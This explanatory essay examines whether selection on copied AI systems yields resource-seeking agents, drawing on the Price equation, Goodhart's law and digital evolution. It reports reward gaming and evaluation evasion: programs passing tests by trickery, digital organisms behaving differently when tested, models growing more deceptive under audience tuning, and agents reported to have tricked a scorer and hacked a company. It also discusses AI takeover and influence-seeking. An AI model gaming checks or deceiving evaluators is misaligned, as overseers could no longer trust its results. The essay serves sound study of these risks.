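# Does selection on replicating systems produce goal-directed, resource-seeking agents?

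## What selection is, and the argument in five premises

One argument in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, comes from evolutionary biology. People copy AI systems, alter the copies, keep some and discard others. Wherever this happens, the variants that leave the most copies come to make up most of the population. A system tends to leave more copies if it works to keep running, to multiply, and to get the computation, energy and money it needs to multiply. So in the long run, the argument goes, most AI systems will be agents that pursue these things, even if nobody set out to build such agents.

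The evolutionary argument holds that machines will have an evolutionary ancestry, as humans do, and that selection will give them a drive for power. It is a reply to some optimists, who say that humans want power because natural selection shaped their ancestors, and that machines have no such ancestry and so no reason to want it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich trace this optimistic view to the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and distinguish the evolutionary argument from another reply, instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that an agent with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help it reach the goal. The evolutionary argument does not assume that the machine already has a goal.

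### Replicators, fitness and Lewontin's conditions

A replicator is anything that leaves copies and whose features affect how many copies it leaves. Examples include a gene, a chain letter, and the file of numerical weights that determines how a language model behaves. A replicator doesn't have to copy itself. The cell's machinery copies a gene, and an engineer copies a file of weights. A replicator also doesn't always interact with the environment directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* credits the philosopher David Hull with the word "interactor" for something that interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. A gene's interactor is usually the organism, and the interactor for a file of weights would be the running system that users try out and then keep or abandon.

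Fitness is the number of copies a variant is expected to leave. It is a statistic about copying, like a birth rate, and does not measure health, merit or purpose. Selection is change in a population's make-up caused by some heritable variants leaving more copies than others.

The usual statement of when selection happens comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's theory down to three conditions:

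- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Differential reproduction: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

Taken strictly, the last condition requires fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that selection needs less than this. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting reproductive success. Lewontin's later wording requires only that the varying traits be heritable.

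The conditions don't require DNA or organisms. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA molecules with chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying errors produced variants, and under some conditions the variants copied faster and took over. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary molecule every 4.1. If the two started in equal numbers and supplies lasted, after 41 minutes there would be about 1,450 resistant molecules for each ordinary one. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the resistant molecule had no advantage. Fitness therefore depends on the environment, and a molecule can have high fitness without wanting anything.

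Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Lewontin says explicitly that competition for a scarce resource is not part of the basic argument, though selection may well involve such competition when supplies run short. The claim that selection produces resource-seekers therefore needs a separate argument.

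Two of Godfrey-Smith's clarifications apply to systems that people design. Variation need not be random, so selection can still occur when engineers design every variant deliberately. The distinction between natural and artificial selection is also unimportant in evolutionary theory, because a breeder's choice of which organisms reproduce is one more cause of unequal reproduction. He also rejects the stricter notion of a replicator as something that passes on its structure faithfully. Parents and offspring need only resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of the two generations do.

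### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions are qualitative. The population geneticist George Price found a way to quantify them, which he set out in a short communication to *Nature* (Price 1970). Frank (2012) derives the general form in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

Let z be any feature that one can measure and w the number of copies an individual leaves, with a bar for the population average. If type i makes up a share qᵢ of the parents, then a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the copies descends from it. Those copies may differ from their parents, by an average amount Δzᵢ. Write out the new average of z, subtract the old one, and the change falls into two parts:

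Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first part, Cov(w, z), is the selection term. This covariance is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when individuals with more of the feature leave more copies. The second part, the transmission term, is the average (written E) difference between copies and their parents, where parents that leave more copies count for more.

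In a population of 100 programs, for example, 50 carry some trait (z = 1) and leave three copies each, while the other 50 lack it (z = 0) and leave one copy each. The originals then go out of use. This leaves 150 + 50 = 200 programs, and the trait's share has risen from 0.50 to 0.75. The equation gives the same answer. Fitness (w) averages 2, z averages 0.5, and the product wz averages 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5. Dividing by average fitness gives 0.25, the whole of the rise. The copies are perfect, so the transmission term is zero. If this continues, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers triples each round, and the trait's share reaches 0.90, then 0.96, and is above 0.99 by the fifth round.

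Now suppose that a third of the carriers' copies lose the trait. Of their 150 copies, 100 keep it, so the share returns to 100 out of 200, or 0.50. The selection term is still +0.25, but the transmission term is −0.25. The population has variation, heredity and a threefold difference in fitness, yet its composition doesn't change. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which twelve individuals with a strongly heritable and advantageous trait produce a next generation identical to their own. In nature the two terms often have opposite signs, and Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes the outcome as a balance between selective improvement and decay in transmission.

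The Price equation is an identity that holds for any two populations whose members can be linked as ancestors and descendants. Price himself applied it outside genetics. If students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, and the course doesn't change IQ, the selection term gives the difference in average IQ between those who enrol and those who pass. Frank called the equation a "mathematical tautology" long before the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield used the phrase as a complaint. They worry that people mistake the equation for a model of the system they are studying. Frank defends it as a useful way to separate selection from everything else, even though it predicts nothing without further assumptions. Both points hold for the argument about AI, because the equation shows which term a claim about selection must address but not which traits make w large.

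The covariance also doesn't show whether the trait causes the difference in reproduction. If the trait in the example did nothing, and its carriers left more copies because they also happened to have a better user interface, the covariance would be the same. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds that there is selection on a trait only if differences in that trait help cause the differences in reproduction.

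### The five premises

A goal-directed agent here means a system that represents some outcome internally and adjusts its behaviour to reach that outcome in varied circumstances, which excludes Spiegelman's RNA.

1. Where things leave copies, and heritable differences among them affect how many, there is selection.
2. Selection spreads whatever causes copying, whether or not anyone intended it.
3. Goal-directed pursuit of survival, copying and resources is an especially good cause of copying.
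4. AI systems meet the conditions for selection, and meet them strongly enough for selection to outweigh design.
5. Therefore the AI systems that come to predominate will be agents of this kind.

Premise 1 is as close to a theorem as the argument gets. As a claim about the selection term, it follows from definitions and algebra. A discovery about AI could show that AI systems fall outside its scope, but could not refute it. The premise does not guarantee evolutionary *change*. In the example with leaky copying, selection acts while the population stays unchanged, and Godfrey-Smith concludes that simple recipes for evolutionary change hold only approximately.

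Premise 2 also follows from the definitions. The covariance of trait and fitness has no term for anyone's intentions, but intentions can still affect fitness. If people copy the programs they find helpful, then helpfulness causes copying and selection spreads helpfulness. Under this premise, though, people don't get *only* what they meant to copy. A company that copies whichever models score best on a test will spread anything that raises scores, a hazard known as Goodhart's law.

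Premise 3 is a generalisation, mostly from animals, and the first step in the argument that is not mathematical. For it to hold, pursuing survival and resources as goals must get a system copied more than the alternatives do, including simple ones like those of a virus and agreeable ones like being useful. Price advised anyone proposing this sort of hypothesis to picture a scatter diagram of number of offspring against the trait, and to ask whether the slope would really differ from zero. For resource-seeking programs, the slope surely depends on who does the copying. It is positive if a program that takes spare memory can use it to make more copies of itself, and negative if the program's owner notices and deletes it. The premise also assumes that resource-seeking agents appear among the variants.

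Premise 4 is a factual claim about AI with two parts, and the second is much harder to defend. AI systems fairly clearly meet the conditions to some degree. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, observe that models replicate through deployment and distillation (training a new model to imitate an old one), vary through training, and compete for computation, capital and attention. It is harder to show that AI systems meet the conditions "strongly enough". Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions set only a minimum, which a process can meet to very different degrees.

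Suppose the trait in the example of the 100 programs is resource-seeking, and developers remove it from some fraction of the carriers' copies. If they remove it from a third, it settles at half the population, as before. If they remove it from two thirds or more, it dies out despite a threefold advantage in copying, because each carrier then leaves at most one copy that still has the trait, while the population as a whole grows faster than that. Removing the trait from copies changes the transmission term of the equation, and developers can also reduce the selection term by copying carriers less often. Whether selection outweighs design therefore depends on the sizes of these effects. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a reason to expect a large transmission term even without human developers: an advanced AI that designs its own successor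 may, in a single generation, produce something that has little in common with it.

The conclusion, 5, depends on 3 and 4, so any doubt about them applies to it too. It also needs both to be true in the same setting. For example, grabbing resources might greatly benefit programs loose on the internet, while the systems that people copy most sit in company data centres, where grabbing resources gets them deleted. Each premise could then be true in some setting without the conclusion being true in any. The conclusion is also about proportions, so it may hold even if many systems are harmless and worrying agents become common only after many rounds of copying.

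### From Butler to the present debate

The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from the future novelist Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler proposed that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals, and that people were in this way creating their own successors. He thought machines would continue to depend on people to reproduce, but allowed that they might one day acquire reproductive organs, since people had every interest in giving them some. His machines have no ambition or avarice and want for nothing. They gain supremacy because people wait on them, so Butler described selection leading to a takeover without producing resource-seeking agents. He expected the machines to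 treat people kindly because they would depend on people, but he still recommended destroying every machine.

In *Artificial Life*, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) predicted that within fifty to a hundred years there would be artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve away from their original design. Their nearest example was the computer virus, which copies itself and uses its host's energy. They conceded that viruses evolve mainly through human programmers, because random changes to the code almost always break it. They expected evolution to be extremely fast once reproduction was partly under conscious control, because organisms could then pass acquired improvements directly to their offspring, as the naturalist Lamarck supposed animals do. Present-day versions of the argument leave out the claim about new life. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI,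 said in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019 that natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first, unless people programmed them correctly. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks built a full argument on Lewontin's conditions, and Boudry and Friederich's paper is a reply to it. Lo and Zhao return to Butler's guess that machines dependent on people would be kind. In their model this can happen, but only while people direct their support to the systems that help them and those systems still need that support.

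## Selecting on a proxy: how Goodhart's law works without anyone intending it

People who decide which AI systems to copy usually can't directly observe the qualities they want. A company that wants a helpful model has to rely on a measurable proxy, such as test results or users' ratings, and may end up spreading features unrelated to helpfulness.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. His original statement, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people start using it to control something. For example, the money supply may move with inflation for years, then stop doing so once a central bank tries to use it to control inflation. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is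 stronger than what Goodhart wrote. Neither version explains why the pattern breaks down.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In their basic model, a person has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and keeps everything that scores above some threshold on the proxy.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so high scorers tend to have more of both. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest are rarely the best. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

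Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high scores come from conditions in which the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it did in ordinary cases. A wind gauge may predict storm damage well until the wind exceeds the gauge's range, after which it reads too low. This failure is hard to foresee because people checked the proxy on ordinary cases.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching anything. In a language-model example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

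Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that exploits the proxy to serve its own goals. According to a University of Bonn interview (2023), the authorities in colonial Hanoi paid rat catchers for each rat's tail. Soon tailless rats were running around the city, presumably because the catchers had released them to breed, and some people set up rat farms.

Only adversarial Goodhart requires someone who games the proxy on purpose. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, and Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as an important form of selection. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, but the person who intervenes may be acting in good faith. In an evolving population, the intervention may not even require a person, since a random mutation can change the score directly.

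### Value plus error

Suppose a system's score is the sum of its real value and an error, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has variance 2 and standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41. The top 1% of a bell curve lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% of systems by score have an average score of 2.67 × 1.41 ≈ 3.8. Value and error vary equally and count equally towards the score, so each contributes half of this average, and the real value of these systems averages only about 1.9.

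Selecting on the score still raises average value much higher, from 0 to 1.9, though selecting the top 1% on value itself would raise it to 2.67. The result gets worse as the score becomes less reliable. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, value would make up only a fifth of the winners' scores.

The effect of further selection depends on whether copies inherit the error. If the error was luck, such as an easy set of test questions, copies of the winners won't inherit it, and they will average 1.9 on the next test, all of it value. But the error may also be a lasting feature of the system, such as a confident tone that graders mistake for accuracy. If copies inherit both value and error, and new variation restores the original spread around the new average, a second round of selection raises the average score from 3.8 to about 7.5, half value and half error. In the Price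 equation, error has the same covariance with fitness as value does, so selection raises both equally, even though nobody in this example is trying to raise the error.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, because one can use Bayes' theorem to discount high scores. Here, the best estimate of a system's value is half its score. Halving the scores corrects people's expectations but doesn't change the ranking, so anyone who copies the top 1% still copies the same systems, including any that ranked high because of error.

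The example is also mild, because very large errors are extremely rare in a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error's distribution). They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Long tails make Goodhart's law more of a threat. If most tricks add little to a score but a few add a thousand points, the systems with the highest scores will be those that use one of these few tricks, and their value may be no better than average.

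Value can suffer in two ways that the example leaves out. It may reach a ceiling, since a correct answer can't become more correct, and any further rise in scores is then error. Or tricks may use up time and effort that real value requires, so that more tricks mean less value.

### Selection without intent

Researchers who evolve computer programs and simulated creatures often run into this problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from them. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably the difference between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

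Researchers used an algorithm called GenProg to evolve a repair for a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, programs scored better the closer their output came to the contents of certain target files. One variant deleted the files, and because of the way the test handled missing files, that variant and all its rivals then got perfect scores. GenProg had no intent to cheat, since it only changes code and keeps what scores well.

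A case from the researcher Charles Ofria looks even more like deceit. He worked with digital organisms, self-copying programs that copy faster if they perform certain tasks. For an experiment on mutation, he wanted to stop them from getting faster. His system measured how fast each new mutant copied itself in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

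Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has an even chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it can copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

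Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms to animals playing dead in front of a predator, but the explanation doesn't require the organisms to know about predators or tests. Mutants that copied quickly in the test disappeared, so mutants that happened to stop copying there, but copied quickly elsewhere, left more descendants. People fear that a deceptive AI would behave well only while it is being tested, a possibility that Harris also treats mathematically. Ofria got this behaviour from programs that had no intentions.

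The individuals under selection can even be honest people. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled 100 laboratories, none of which cheats. One in ten hypotheses they test is true. Each lab detects 80% of the true effects it looks for, and can publish new findings only if they are positive. Labs differ in effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, and more effort means fewer false positives but slower work. At every time step an old lab closes, and a lab with a successful publication record founds a new one, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes.

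All labs start with an effort of 75. At that level, the model's equations give a 5% chance of a positive result when a hypothesis is false, and a lab starts a study in about 62% of time steps. It publishes 0.078 findings per step, and 36% of them are false. A lab with the minimum effort of 1 has a false-positive rate of 67% and starts a study at every step. It publishes 0.68 findings per step, nearly nine times as many, and 88% of them are false. Because it works faster, it also publishes more true findings than the high-effort lab (0.08 per step against 0.05). When Smaldino and McElreath let effort evolve over a million steps, it fell and false discoveries rose.

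Severe punishment didn't stop effort from declining. Smaldino and McElreath added replication to their model, and fined a lab 100 times the value of a new finding whenever another lab failed to reproduce one of its results. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. Some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and these labs did best of all and started the new labs.

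*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent rebuild of the model; the original authors joined the project only later. The rebuild reproduced the main results but exposed a coding error in one simulation, where labs' tendency to replicate earlier studies could evolve. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a correction, and their conclusions still hold.

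The model shows that honest labs can drift into bad science, but the evidence that real labs have done so is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath looked at 44 reviews of statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect) in research published between 1960 and 2011. Power to detect small effects averaged 24% and did not improve, despite decades of advice to use larger samples. That fits their model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that researchers knowingly cut corners. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) found that reforms such as publishing negative results can hold back the drift into bad science.

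### Is it all one phenomenon?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that failures like these share a cause. Whenever incentives or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, they say, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They call the result proxy failure and look for it in brains, economies and ecosystems. In their account the failure is often partial, and much of their work concerns mechanisms that keep it in check.

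The journal published the article with responses from other researchers. One commentator thought it still lacked a fully general account of proxy failure, and found it misleading to speak of "goals" and "agents" in physiology and ecology. Another objected to the story of the Hanoi rats, arguing that counting dead rats was part of a set of exploitative colonial practices rather than a faulty proxy for a sensible goal, and that the French had built the sewers where the rats thrived. A third thought the article understated proxy failure in universities, where different parties make each other's failures worse.

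The objection about goals matters most for the evolutionary argument. A proxy has to stand for something that somebody wants. Dog breeders and companies that copy high-scoring models both want something. But if programs spread across the internet without anyone choosing them, there is no proxy to fail, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. So Goodhart's law explains how people can control which systems get copied and still end up with systems they didn't want, but it doesn't apply to systems outside anyone's control.

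### Language models tuned to win audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for the effect in two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. A separate language model then checked the messages for misconduct.

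After training with text feedback, both models beat their untrained versions in all three tasks. The margins ranged from almost nothing, with Qwen winning 50.5% of sales contests, to 57.5% for Qwen on social media. The percentage of messages that the checker flagged changed as follows:

| Misconduct | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
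| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. For instance, one pitch for a watch case came to advertise its soft silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description. Most of the rises are small in absolute terms, and the abstract makes the results look more consistent than they are. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, but Llama's disinformation fell as its posts became more popular. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods.

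The gains in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales texts to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The increases in misconduct were less consistent. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation rose again. On average, disinformation in elections did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

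The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so a false claim could win as many votes as a true one of equal appeal. This is a real instance of the error term in the worked example. But El and Zou don't show that the false claims won the votes. After training, Qwen's pitches misrepresented products about 40% more often but won hardly any more customers, so some of the misconduct may just be a side effect of a new writing style. They also note that real users have other sources of information and can punish fabrication, which might reduce the effect. The audience also selected among messages rather than models. Training changed one model to write more like the winning pitches, which is closer to reward hacking than to competition between lineages.

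There is similar evidence from much more capable systems. For the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the behaviour of OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt's summary (2026) describes the agents coordinating for days to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

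### From gaming the score to seeking influence

The evolutionary argument needs systems that pursue their own survival and spread, not just systems that game their scores. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential essay by an alignment researcher, describes both. In the first part, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which leads to a slow catastrophe. In the second, training produces "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, which Christiano thinks competitive economies and natural ecosystems also produce. These patterns can come to dominate a system's behaviour and cause sudden breakdowns.

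Goodhart's law is enough for the first part. The second also requires that training produces influence-seeking systems and that seeking influence is an especially good way to score well. There is some reason to believe this. If a system wants influence and understands that developers deploy the systems with the highest scores, it has a reason to do well on whatever test they use, including tests of honesty.

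But a system with a reason to score well won't necessarily score better than others. If an influence-seeking system and an honest one both answer every question correctly, people will copy them equally often. The covariance between influence-seeking and fitness is then zero, so selection neither spreads the influence-seeker nor removes it, and how common such systems become will depend on how often training happens to produce them. Selection favours them only if they outscore the alternatives, which include systems that just do the task well and systems that use a simple trick like returning an empty list. The trick also seems much easier to arrive at. GenProg could produce it by changing some code, whereas an influence-seeker needs some understanding of how its score affects its future.

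None of the evidence so far establishes this premise, because an agent can try hard to game its scorer without caring how many copies of itself exist. Smaldino and McElreath's careless labs multiply without trying to. El and Zou measured whether their models made false claims, not whether they wanted to be deployed, and models that won an audience weren't copied more as a result. Ofria's organisms come closest, since their copying rate kept rising despite his efforts to hold it down. But they were selected directly for copying, and they could evolve to copy faster without representing copying as a goal.

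## Fitness and goals: what a selected individual actually pursues

Biologists often say that an animal is "trying" to leave offspring, and they can mean three things by this. They can mean that the animal's traits lead it to leave more copies than others do, which is a claim about fitness. They can mean that leaving offspring is an as-if goal, a quantity that the animal's behaviour looks designed to maximise, whatever goes on inside the animal. Or they can mean that leaving offspring is a represented goal, an outcome that the animal models internally and chooses actions to bring about. The evolutionary argument concludes that selection will produce agents with represented goals, but much of the evidence from biology is about fitness and as-if goals.

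### A bacterium, a warbler and a person

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often if the sugar around it has become more concentrated over the past few seconds, so it drifts towards sugar. This raises its fitness, because well-fed cells divide sooner, and the cell behaves as if reaching sugar were its goal. But it only registers whether the concentration is rising, and nothing in it represents a sugary place it hasn't reached. Bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that fit their receptors but don't feed them.

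An organism's as-if goal can be ambiguous because the quantity it tracks can differ from the one that selection favoured. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses plankton that move up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Experiments with lamps can show that they follow light, but the behaviour probably spread because of a benefit that goes along with light in nature, such as safety from predators.

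What an individual pursues can differ from what increases its fitness, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick. The chick has usually pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, so feeding it does nothing for the warbler's fitness and takes time the warbler might have spent raising another brood. In a normal nest, feeding begging chicks is a good way to raise offspring. The warbler may well represent some outcomes, such as getting an insect back to the nest. If it also represents raising its own offspring, that goal doesn't stop it from feeding a chick several times its size.

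A person using contraception clearly has represented goals, since she knows that sex can lead to pregnancy and acts to prevent it. Of the three, only she can think about having more offspring, and she chooses not to have them.

Okasha describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses to test whether an animal represents a goal. For the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive to it. If the rat stops pressing, it had been pressing to get the food rather than out of habit. For the second, the animal must learn when a different action starts to produce the food. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria, but Okasha thinks the second is too strict because it requires the animal to learn about causes. Clever behaviour alone is weak evidence that an animal represents a goal. For example, *Portia* spiders appear to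 plan detours to their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

### Grafen's case for maximisers

Many biologists who study behaviour assume that organisms act as if they were maximising fitness. Alan Grafen has tried to justify this assumption mathematically. His Formal Darwinism project, which he reviews in *The formal darwinism project in outline* (Grafen 2014), links equations for changes in gene frequencies to optimisation programs, each consisting of a set of feasible options and a quantity to maximise.

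The main links are conditional statements about a population:

- If all individuals do equally well and nobody could do better, selection changes no gene frequency, and no feasible variant would spread.
- If all do equally well but a better option is feasible, selection changes nothing yet, but a variant with the better option would spread.
- If some do better than others, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with how well its carriers do, as in the Price equation.
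- If selection changes nothing and no feasible variant would spread, everyone is behaving optimally.

These links are weaker than they sound. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that Grafen assumes nothing about how many options are feasible. If an animal's development allows only two poor designs, the less poor one counts as optimal. The links also hold in populations that never reach the optimum. Suppose individuals with two different versions of a gene do best, as happens with the sickle-cell gene where malaria is common. Suppose also that those with two copies of either version do equally badly. Both versions then settle at a frequency of one half. With random mating, half of each new generation has two copies of the same version and is suboptimal, even though gene frequencies have stopped changing.

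In Grafen's original version of the third link, there is "scope for selection" whenever some individuals do worse than others. The sickle-cell case looks like a counterexample, but Okasha and Paternotte explain that Grafen counts any conceivable gene, including genes that nobody in the population carries. They suggest that the links are more useful as conditions that any definition of fitness should satisfy. Biologists who assume maximisation can still defend the assumption by pointing to its success in explaining particular traits, but that defence doesn't come from Grafen's theorems. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015) likewise recommends looking for principles that hold under certain conditions, then showing that a given trait evolved under those conditions.

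To cover social behaviour, Grafen extended his result to inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, object that the extension requires fitness effects to be additive, meaning that the effect of one individual's act on another can't depend on how the other behaves, though in social life it usually does.

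Selection among individuals also needn't maximise anything for the population. Imagine a large, well-mixed population in which everyone has 10 offspring. A mutant has one more, but leaves a random neighbour with three fewer. At every stage mutants average one more offspring than the rest, so they take over, and the population average is then 10 + 1 − 3 = 8. Lehmann and Rousset derive the general result that average fecundity can fall while selection proceeds. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that selection maximises even a quantity closely related to fitness when a trait's success depends on how common it is.

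### When an organism counts as an agent

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when biologists may treat an organism as an agent with a goal. He rejects most descriptions of evolution itself as an agent, but defends describing organisms this way if they have "unity of purpose", meaning that their traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. Biologists can describe what the heart or the spines of a cactus do without assuming anything about the organism's other traits, but to say what goal the whole organism has, they must assume that its traits work together.

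Organisms usually behave as if they had a single goal, because they have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes. Okasha's later paper describes some exceptions. Some male fruit flies of the species *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that disrupt the production of sperm carrying the Y chromosome. These flies make far fewer working sperm, but all their offspring inherit the X chromosome, so its genes spread. Another exception is an ant infected with a liver fluke. It forages normally during the day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps on to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and the fluke can complete its life cycle. Biologists who assumed that everything the ant does serves its own survival would misunderstand this behavior. Strong selection can therefore produce an organism that does not behave as if it had a single goal.

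An organism can have unity of purpose without representing any goals. Hormones cause worker honeybees to eat eggs laid by other workers. A biologist might say that the bees want the queen's offspring to survive, as a way of describing why the behaviour evolved, but Okasha is explicit that they don't really want anything.

Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* argues that unity comes in degrees, in people as well as in animals, so the unity condition can't settle when to stop talking about an organism and start talking about its genes. He discusses fire ants whose workers kill queens that lack a gene variant the workers carry. One can call the killing the gene's strategy or the ant's, and it isn't clear what would rule out either description. Biologists also disagree about whether describing genes and organisms as having goals is worth the risk of confusion. Godfrey-Smith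 has called it "Darwinian paranoia". Gardner (2019) replies to Okasha that people solve logical problems much more easily when they involve agents with goals, so biologists who think in these terms notice more. This supports using goals as a research tool, but a tool for predicting behaviour need not describe what causes it.

### What the maximised quantity depends on

In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (2015), Lehmann, Alger and Weibull ask what an organism's goal would be if it did behave as if it had a single one. Their model has infinitely many patches of land, with the same number of adults on each. Adults interact, have offspring asexually and may die. Some offspring stay on their patch and others move to a random one, where they compete to replace the adults that died. Each individual inherits a rule for how to behave, which can be anything from a reflex to a neural network.

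A strategy is uninvadable if every mutant that appears among individuals using it eventually dies out. Lehmann and colleagues compare uninvadable strategies with Nash equilibria, in which no individual could better achieve its goal by changing only its own behaviour. If the uninvadable strategies are the same as the Nash equilibria for some goal, individuals behave as if they had freely chosen their actions to achieve that goal.

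They first prove that a strategy is uninvadable exactly when no mutant has higher lineage fitness than the residents. Lineage fitness is the average number of surviving descendants that a member of a local family line leaves per time period, taken over the whole life of that line on its patch. An individual can't simply adopt lineage fitness as its goal, because it depends on how many relatives share the patch over many generations, and selection changes that number.

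They then try two goals that an individual could have. One is its own fitness plus the fitness of its neighbours, weighted by relatedness, which is close to the textbook account of inclusive fitness. The other is the average fitness it would have if some neighbours, as many as are likely to be relatives, acted as it does. Neither goal always matches the uninvadable strategies. In an example with two adults on each patch, a strategy can be uninvadable at low migration rates even though it isn't an equilibrium for individuals with the textbook goal. With other parameter values, a strategy can be an equilibrium for such individuals even though it can be invaded. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that no simple and general goal emerges, though their results don't prove that no suitable goal exists.

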